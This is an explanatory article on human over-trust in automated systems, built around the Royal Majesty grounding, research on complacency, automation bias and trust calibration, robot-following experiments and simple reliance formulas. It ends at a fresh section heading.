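# Over-trust in automated systems and the failure to intervene

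## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Over-trust in automation is expecting an automated system to do its task correctly when its actual reliability in that situation does not warrant it. It matters because people who work beside a system with a good record tend to check it less, accept its errors, and step in late or not at all when it fails. Researchers first studied the problem in process plants and cockpits, then in ships, cars and hospitals, and now study it in people who use AI models for advice or hand them whole tasks. Most of the vocabulary and one of the best documented cases date from before the research on AI models.

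### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, a passage of about 677 nautical miles. At 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

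About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the GPS antenna cable came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its manufacturer, Raytheon, had designed it to do. It estimated the ship's position from the last good fix, the compass heading and the measured speed. Dead reckoning does not correct for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to check for that mark, because its designers expected a failed GPS to send blank or frozen positions. So the autopilot kept steering by the estimated position, and the radar map kept showing the ship on its planned track.

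The warnings were weak. The receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and from then on its small screen showed DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, meaning it had no valid satellite position. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it. The officers relied on a different alarm, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm stayed silent.

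By the NTSB's count, nobody intervened for more than 34 hours. Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required, but he took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to agree with the map. A second radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, worked independently of the GPS and showed the true position at the place of the grounding, but the second officer, who had the last watch, treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The crew usually set the depth alarm at 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was at 0, the harbour setting. At 3 metres it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

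The crew had plainer cues in the last few hours. Early in the evening the chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun but took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck some 17 miles to the west. After dark the lookouts reported a yellow light, then a group of high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master ran to the bridge only when the ship sheered off course. He switched on the second radar, found Nantucket less than ten miles away and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship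 grounded before the helmsman could respond.

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first among the causes. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. The navigation equipment had been accurate for three and a half years, and the investigators thought the officers may have concluded from this that they no longer needed the old practice of using two independent sources.

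### From the ironies of automation to trust

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, described much of this in general terms twelve years before the grounding. *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about industrial process control. She argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

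Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", which seems to describe the Royal Majesty's hourly fixes. The owners also installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, so no person can check those decisions as they are made. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice. An automatic controller can also hide a growing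 fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The officers of the Royal Majesty did not need to navigate more accurately than the GPS to check it, because they had Loran-C, a depth sounder, charts and lookouts. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a word for their case. The argument is strongest when the operator has only the system's own output to go on.

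*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names three ways in which the partnership between people and automation fails. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Bainbridge had already reported an example from an automated plant, where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people around it. The operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation, which makes misuse and disuse more likely. By these definitions, the officers' over-reliance on their system was misuse, and Majesty Cruise Line's earlier decisions were abuse. The company bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered, and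 it had the GPS set to fall back on dead reckoning without anyone telling the manufacturer.

These categories sort the failures but don't explain why a given person relies too much or too little. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), tried to explain this through trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system produce an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, which means following the system's output or leaving the system in charge.

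Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust is trust above that level, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. They add two other properties. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or a particular moment. The Royal Majesty's officers did not adjust their trust to the moment. Their confidence in the GPS was reasonable over the equipment's whole service life, but it did not change when the receiver lost the satellite signal, and it was far too high for the 34 hours that followed.

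Lee and See divide what people know about a system into three kinds: its performance (what it has done and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Information of all three kinds could help people calibrate their trust. Lee and See warned, however, that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people must also be able to take it in. The letters DR and SOL, for example, were available throughout the voyage, but the crew did not take them in.

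### How the terms differ

Writers on automation often use the neighbouring terms as if they were interchangeable. They refer to different things.

| Term | Meaning | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Trust higher than the system's reliability in the situation warrants | The officers believed the GPS position after the antenna had failed |
| Under-trust | Trust lower than that reliability warrants | The second officer supposed that the radar had missed a buoy, when there was no buoy there |
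| Complacency | Checking a system less often than its risk of failure warrants | The second officer did not compare the GPS with Loran-C |
| Automation bias | Using the system's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence oneself | The chief officer identified a buoy from the map and saw no need to confirm it by eye |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not report it | No alarm sounded, so nobody suspected the GPS |
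| Commission error | Acting on a wrong output although contrary evidence was available | The second officer reported a buoy as sighted because the GPS put the ship on track |

Over-trust is a state of mind, complacency is a pattern of looking, automation bias is a way of deciding, and the two kinds of error are outcomes. They often occur together but need not. An overworked operator may fail to check a system he thoroughly distrusts. Another may check constantly, see the contrary evidence and still follow the machine, which is automation bias without complacency. The second officer came close to this in his last two hours, when the lookouts brought him the evidence and he set it aside. The NTSB described the watch officers as "sailing the map display".

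### Putting numbers on reliance

Experiments usually study a simpler situation than a ship's bridge. A system gives an answer, and a person accepts or rejects it. The *over-reliance rate*, O, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that users accept. The *under-reliance rate*, U, is the share of its correct outputs that they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that measured reliance objectively in this sense. It found that the measures still vary between studies, but the underlying idea is stable: reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

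We can use these two rates to calculate what the person contributes. Suppose the system is correct with probability p and the task has only two possible answers, so rejecting the system's answer means choosing the other one. There are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System correct | Right answer: p(1 − U) | Wrong answer: pU |
| System wrong | Wrong answer: (1 − p)O | Right answer: (1 − p)(1 − O) |

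The joint accuracy of person and system is the sum of the two cells with right answers:

A = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O)

If a system is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and its users reject 10% of its correct outputs (U = 0.1) and accept 60% of its wrong ones (O = 0.6), their combined accuracy is A = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, which is lower than the system's accuracy alone. In 1,000 decisions, the users catch 40 of the system's 100 errors but overturn 90 of its 900 correct answers.

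The human adds value when A is greater than p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves

(1 − p)(1 − O) > pU

so the errors caught must outnumber the correct answers spoiled. Where U is above zero, this can be rearranged as

(1 − O) / U > p / (1 − p)

The left side is the user's discrimination, or how many times more likely the user is to reject a wrong output than a correct one. The right side is the odds that the system is correct. The users in the example are four times more likely to reject a wrong output, but the odds are nine to one, so they lower accuracy. The same users would break even with a system that is right 80% of the time and would improve one that is right 70% of the time, from 0.70 to 0.75. The more accurate the system, the more discriminating a user must be to improve on it. At 99% accuracy the odds are 99 to one, and even a user who catches every error makes the results worse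 by rejecting slightly more than 1% of the correct outputs.

General suspicion does not help either. Someone who rejects a fifth of all outputs at random lowers accuracy from 90% to 74%. The overall rate of agreement is also not very informative. The users in the example accept most of the system's errors, even though their 87% acceptance rate looks almost perfectly calibrated to its 90% accuracy.

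On a task with more than two answers, a user who rightly rejects an output may still choose another wrong answer, so the second term shrinks and the human helps less than the formula implies. The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. The users in the example would still be worth having if each system error they caught prevented more than 2.25 times the harm caused by each needless override (90 divided by 40). Accuracy also doesn't measure effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell when operators had a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

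A high O also does not prove that the system misled anyone, because people who see the advice from the start would have given some of the same wrong answers unaided. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answered once before seeing the advice and again afterward. Researchers could then tell whether the advice had changed an answer, but the task was somewhat less realistic, since answering first may make people think harder than they otherwise would.

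### When a missed failure counts as complacency

Failing to look, unlike accepting a wrong answer, usually leaves no record, so researchers have often inferred complacency from the fact that an operator missed a system failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this inference in 2000. Someone who watches many instruments cannot watch all of them at once, so even an ideal monitor would look at each only from time to time. Suppose the best possible schedule gives one instrument a glance every ten minutes, and a fault shows on it for one minute. The ideal monitor will miss that fault nine times in ten. A miss is therefore evidence of complacency only if researchers can show that the operator looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

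They also objected on moral grounds. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on whether accident investigators should use the word, quotes them as saying that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Investigators can come to use the label out of habit. The same article reports that when Britain's rail accident investigators classified accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. Aerossurance wondered whether the term had served as a convenient label.

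The objection only partly excuses the officers of the Royal Majesty. No sampling schedule would have let them catch a one-second chirp in another room, and that failure belongs to the designers and the installer. But DR and SOL stayed on the screen from the first afternoon to the grounding, and the officers read their coordinates off that same screen every hour. They looked often enough but didn't notice the letters beside the numbers. A count of glances would have missed this, though it would have shown how seldom anyone checked Loran-C.

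Researchers have since tried to supply the missing standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the optimal looking strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable incurred larger penalties. That supports the existence of complacency in the strict sense. The model also implies that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This is odd, since a sensible monitor would presumably spend less time on something that hardly ever fails, and it suggests that the verdict depends heavily on the penalties the modeller chooses.

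### Why trust ratings and behaviour come apart

Asking people how much they trust a system is far easier than recording what they do with each of its outputs, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review also collected subjective ratings. These ratings can differ from people's behavior for several reasons.

Trust is not the only factor that determines whether people rely on a system. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may also have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it. For example, an employee who distrusts a piece of software but is required to use it will show high reliance and give it a low trust rating.

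The two measures also differ in how specific they are. A questionnaire usually collects one general impression, while reliance consists of many separate decisions, and over-reliance concerns only the decisions in which the system was wrong. Two people who give the same rating can differ completely in which outputs they accept. Trust can also rise for a poor reason, such as the system agreeing with what the user already thought, and a rating does not measure whether those shared opinions were correct.

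People who score high on a complacency questionnaire can be better at detecting automation failures than people who score low. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. High scorers detected 53.4% of the system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system, as some studies of trust between people have found, but they say this needs further investigation.

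## How a good record leads people to stop checking

The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted the GPS because it had worked for three and a half years. Over-trust often starts like this, with a system that deserved most of the trust people gave it. Trust also depends on what users hear about a system and how it looks, especially before they have used it themselves.

### Experience against advice

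Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) reproduced the process on a small scale in *The Development of Overtrust*. They asked 110 people to imagine going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and facts that most of them enjoyed, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help if it had not eaten. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

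Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. Under the rules of the game, checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week, would have kept the cat safe, because the robot could then miss at most two feedings before the owner found out. Participants came close to that rate in the first week, averaging 3.2 checks, but the average fell to 2.3 in the third as the robot kept working, and 64 of the 110 cats died.

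Ullrich and colleagues also varied what people knew in advance. Half saw a video of the robot preparing food properly, and half saw it fail. Half read enthusiastic customer reviews, and half read disappointed ones. The video made a large difference at first, with average trust at 6.5 after the good one and 3.5 after the bad one. After a week of successful feedings, people who had seen the robot fail trusted it almost as much as those who had seen it work (6.8 against 7.6). Neither the video nor the reviews had a significant effect on the number of checks or on how many cats died. The cats were imaginary, and people might check more often on real ones.

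Advance information may count for more when people have little time to learn from experience. Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler put 40 people through a 17-minute simulated motorway drive in a car that drove itself but sometimes needed the driver to take over. The car behaved identically for everyone, but one group was given introductory information meant to raise their trust and the other was given information meant to lower it. The drivers had another task to do between traffic situations, and the group with the favourable introduction looked at that task more and at the road less. In the one situation where drivers had to take over to avoid a collision, this group reacted on average more than a second later than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. In a blog post titled *Driver Research*, the simulator company FAAC took the work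 as a sign that very small changes to driver training could help people rely on such cars to the right degree.

These are small numbers, and 17 minutes is too short to show whether the effect of an introduction lasts. On the road, experience may quickly replace it. In *Do you trust me?*, a 2023 study, an experimenter in the back seat secretly acted as the automated system. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. *Do you trust me?* concludes that they trusted the system, but the study did not measure trust with a questionnaire. Participants might also have done nothing because they were startled or saw that the car was already swerving.

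### When people follow a robot that has just failed

If people went only by experience, they would stop following a machine after watching it fail. Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues expected this result from the experiment they describe in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway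 through which they had both come in.

All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, including the half who had seen it lose its way. Another 16 took part in smaller variants with robots that performed worse. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For six others, it pointed during the emergency into a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Gizmodo reported that two of those six squeezed past a couch into the dark, two stood beside the robot until the researchers came for them, and two left through the emergency exit. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that 40 people followed or stayed with the robot,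 one more than in Robinette's account. They were 27 of the 29 who had seen it fail and all 13 who had not.

People who followed the robot to the back exit could reasonably have supposed that a rescue robot had information about where the fire was, even if it was bad at finding conference rooms. The dark room is a clearer test of over-trust, because participants could see evidence against the robot and four of the six still went where it pointed or stayed beside it. But six people are too few to support a percentage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, errors during the emergency were the only thing the researchers found that persuaded anyone not to follow the robot.

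It is also unclear whether the volunteers trusted the robot. Some said afterwards that they thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and others may have followed the robot out of politeness. Many did not notice the exit sign, so they may not have known they had a choice. When the researchers asked, 81% agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner thinks they inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

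Earlier versions of the experiment, run on a computer screen, had different results. Participants had to find their way through a maze and could choose to follow a robot guide. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency, one failure by the robot halved the number who chose to follow it in the next round. When only a $1 bonus was at stake, the number fell by 30%, and many who said they no longer trusted the robot still used it because they thought a poor guide was better than none. A visible failure can therefore reduce reliance sharply when people decide calmly whether to use the system again. In the smoke, the volunteers may have been too hurried or stressed to think about what they had seen, and the robot may have seemed to be in charge.

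Several participants later said that one reason they followed the robot was its sign, which lit up during the evacuation. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested appearance more directly, using a robot that participants had no experience with. They placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard student residences, and a hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who got in this way. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub.

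| What the robot asked | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to come in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asking to come in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asking to go out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

The box of cookies made people who were alone four times as likely to open the door. Whether the robot was coming in or going out made no statistically significant difference, so the study does not show that security was much on people's minds. In 15 of the 72 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they let it through anyway. Some may have thought of a bomb only afterwards, when the interviewer asked about their concerns.

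Booth and colleagues count every case of someone letting the robot in as over-trust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot is not deceptive or dangerous. That seems too broad, since one participant let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. People also open doors for other people, and Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Comparing the plain robot with the one dressed for deliveries is more informative, because a costume that anyone could buy had a large effect on what people did.

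### What a clean record proves

A machine's record of success is much better evidence of its safety or reliability than a costume is, and we can calculate how much confidence that record justifies.

Suppose a system has done a task n times without a failure, and that each time it has the same unknown probability f of failing, independently of the other times. Suppose also that before the first trial we consider every value of f between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, so after seeing them the probability density of f is

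(n + 1)(1 − f)ⁿ

The average of this distribution, 1/(n + 2), is the failure rate we should now expect. For an upper bound, we want the value u that f has a 95% chance of being below. This gives (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, u is about 3/n when n is large.

| Successes without a failure | Expected failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4.3% | 12.7% |
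| 100 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The first row shows the cat owners' position after three good weeks. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next m trials will also be failure-free is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the cat owners this is 22/29, so they should have expected a 24% chance of at least one missed feeding in the final week. When m equals n, the chance is always slightly more than one half, so a clean record of any length gives only about even odds that the next stretch of the same length will be clean.

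A uniform prior is a pessimistic starting point for most products, since it makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below it. Someone who knows how a manufacturer tested a machine, or how similar machines have performed, can reasonably start with more confidence, but that extra confidence comes from the tests and the similar machines. The upper bound of 3/n depends much less on the prior. Even without a prior, a machine with that failure rate would have a run of n successes only about 5% of the time.

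The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. Some failures are obvious, but a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed. If a user has received 1,000 outputs and checked one in twenty, she has 50 verified successes, and her upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%. As people check less, the apparent record of success keeps growing, but the number of verified successes hardly increases.

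One failure also often makes another more likely. A jammed feeder stays jammed until someone clears it, so once one feeding has failed, the next will probably fail too. If each feeding instead had an independent 4.3% chance of failing, two particular feedings in a row would both fail only about once in 500 times.

The most important assumption is that conditions stay the same. Suppose the system has one failure rate, f, in familiar conditions and another, g, in new ones. All n successes took place in familiar conditions, so their probability is still (1 − f)ⁿ, which does not depend on g. If we had no reason to connect the two rates, even a million successes would not change what we believe about g. With a uniform prior on g, we would still expect the system to fail half the time in new conditions.

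Even a small share of unfamiliar cases can therefore account for most of the risk. After 1,000 successes, if 1% of future uses fall under new conditions, the expected overall failure rate is 0.99 × 1/1,002 + 0.01 × 1/2, or about 0.6%. That is six times the estimate from the record alone, and more than four fifths of it comes from the new conditions. In practice the two rates are usually somewhat related, since a car that steers well in sunshine will probably steer tolerably in light rain, but judging how closely requires knowing how the system works. The Royal Majesty's GPS had built up its record with the antenna attached, so nobody could have learned from that record how the bridge would behave with the antenna disconnected.

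Trust can also lead people to use a system in new conditions. Ullrich and colleagues point out that designers build and test a system for a certain range of situations, in which it nearly always works. Users come to trust it through these successes and then try it outside that range, where it is more likely to fail, for example by using an autopilot on a winding mountain road. The successes that made them confident are less relevant there.

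### How checking declines

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran two experiments with 40 participants to measure how an automated system's steady record affects the way people monitor it. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, participants kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and participants had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the share switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

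People detected about 33% of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. The number of failures does not explain it, because average reliability over the whole experiment was the same in both conditions. It seems that people gradually stopped checking a system whose reliability stayed the same, while changes in reliability gave them reason to keep checking.

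When the gauges were the participants' only task, they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability was constant. Their monitoring declined only when other tasks also needed their attention. Incident reports from real flights are consistent with this finding. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents in which pilots or controllers had lost track of the situation. Failure to monitor was the largest problem, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on the automation.

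Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments to date in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed an explanation based on attention. Their model starts with three influences on how much attention a person gives to an automated task: the person's own tendencies, such as a general confidence in technology; the automation, especially its reliability and consistency; and the situation, above all how many other tasks the person has. When the automation is steady and the person is busy, the person's attention shifts to the tasks that aren't automated.

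A person may stop looking at the underlying information, such as the gauges, or may look at it without taking it in, as the ship's officers did with the letters DR and SOL. Either way, the person becomes less aware of the situation. But this saves effort, and nothing bad happens while the automation works, so the person becomes a little more likely to do the same next time. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 paper on driving, describes a similar loop, in which good performance raises trust and drivers who trust the car watch the road less.

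The loop can also reverse. When the automation fails and the person notices, they trust it less and check it more. In the cat experiment, average trust fell from 7.8 to 3.4 after the failures. But a reliable system rarely fails, each uneventful day strengthens the habit of not checking, and a person who has stopped checking may miss a failure when it happens.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Practice with a system that works adds to the good record that produced the complacency. Training in which the system is made to fail, by contrast, gives people experience that ordinary practice lacks. People who work with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, also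 tend to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience.

Gawron also describes experiments by Victor Riley in which participants could sort characters into letters and numbers themselves or leave the job to an automatic aid. Between 35% and 50% of students used the aid, depending on workload, and that share did not fall after the aid had failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

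Personality may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught more failures than people who scored low. Gawron reports the opposite from a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues. Among the 40 students in that experiment, high scorers were worse both at monitoring the automation and at steering by hand. The students' complacency scores also correlated strongly with their scores for boredom and everyday lapses of attention. The questionnaire may have picked out students who were generally inattentive, which would explain why they also did worse at steering, which was not automated.

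### Rare errors are harder to see

Even people who keep looking become less likely to find errors as errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools among pictures of overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

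The same thing happens to specialists. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%.

People seem to adapt to rarely finding anything. They stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. They therefore raise fewer false alarms, and if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, this adjustment may even improve their overall accuracy. It becomes a problem when a miss is much more harmful, as in cancer screening.

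Every improvement in an automated system therefore makes its remaining errors harder for a supervisor to catch. If the luggage figures also held for automation, a person reviewing a system that is wrong half the time would miss 7% of its errors, and a person reviewing one that is wrong 1% of the time would miss 30%. Far fewer errors would still get through with the better system, 3 in 1,000 outputs instead of 35. But a test full of planted errors would overestimate the share of errors the reviewer catches in normal use.

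### Whether it is rational to stop checking

It could be objected that there is often nothing wrong with any of this. Checking takes time, and people who check a system that almost never fails may be wasting theirs. A check is worth making when

f × d × L > c

where f is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error in time, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an employee approves payments that a program has prepared. A careful check costs her $5 worth of effort and finds half of the errors, and an error that gets through costs her $2,000, perhaps in a lost bonus. Checking pays for her if f is above 5/(0.5 × 2,000), which is 0.5%, or one payment in 200. By the clean-record formula, the expected failure rate falls to that level after 198 correct payments. If she checks the first 198 and then stops, she is behaving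 quite sensibly by her own accounts.

The flight-simulator results partly fit this picture. Looking at a gauge takes time from other work, so people should look more when they have no other work, and they did. The difference between constant and variable automation is harder to explain, because the average failure rate was the same. But a person who has seen the system's reliability change has good reason to keep checking for further changes. The formula leaves this out because it treats each check only as a way of catching one error. Checking also helps the user estimate f, which is most useful when f may have changed, and a user who never checks cannot find out that checking has become worthwhile.

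Some failures to check cannot be defended this way. The Royal Majesty's GPS had been in service for about 30,000 hours, so a generous estimate of its chance of failing in any given hour was one in 30,000. If only one such failure in a hundred would have led to a grounding, and a grounding cost $7 million, then an hourly comparison of the GPS with Loran-C was worth about $2.30. It would have taken an officer perhaps a minute, which in 1995 was worth well under a dollar. This calculation leaves out the safety of everyone aboard, including the officers. The comparison was therefore worth making even after years of good service, and habit and inattention explain its omission better than self-interest does.

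A choice can also be sensible for the user but wrong for everyone else. In the pet-feeding experiment, the participants enjoyed the jungle trips while the cat bore the risk. The employee is in a similar position if each wrong payment costs $100,000, of which she bears $2,000 and the firm and its customers bear the rest. If the whole loss is counted, checking is worthwhile whenever f is above 5/(0.5 × 100,000), or one payment in 10,000. She should keep checking until about 10,000 payments have gone through without an error, but based on her own share of the loss, she has reason to stop after about 200.

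Suppose the program's true error rate is one in 1,000. If the employee checks the next 10,000 payments, she spends $50,000 worth of effort and catches five of the ten errors. Those five would have cost her $10,000, so she comes out $40,000 ahead by not checking, but they cost the others $490,000. She has not misjudged the program, and a more accurate estimate of its reliability would not change her decision. Her employer could change it only by making checking less work for her or by making her bear more of the loss.

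## Why people accept a wrong answer they could have caught

An employee who has stopped checking payments misses an error because she never looks at it. But people also accept wrong outputs when contrary evidence is within reach, or even in front of them. Psychologists who worked with pilots began to document this in the early 1990s.

In one early experiment, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

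*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a more controlled experiment with 80 students. In a simple flight simulator, they used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events on the gauges or map and told them which button to press. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

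Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Afterwards, all the participants correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate, so they had not misunderstood the task. On average they thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so they followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy.

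Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the difference in missed events as a warning about modern cockpit design. A more worrying comparison is with an imaginary student who always obeys the aid, and who would score 88. The real students beat that score by less than one event in a hundred, even though they had perfect gauges in front of them. They resisted about two of the six wrong instructions and noticed between three and four of the six unannounced events, but they also got five of the correctly announced events wrong.

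In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. When the pilots described their decisions later, they were also likely to remember expected signs that had not been there.

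Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that working in pairs did not help. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when the system gives no instruction.

### How a wrong output takes hold

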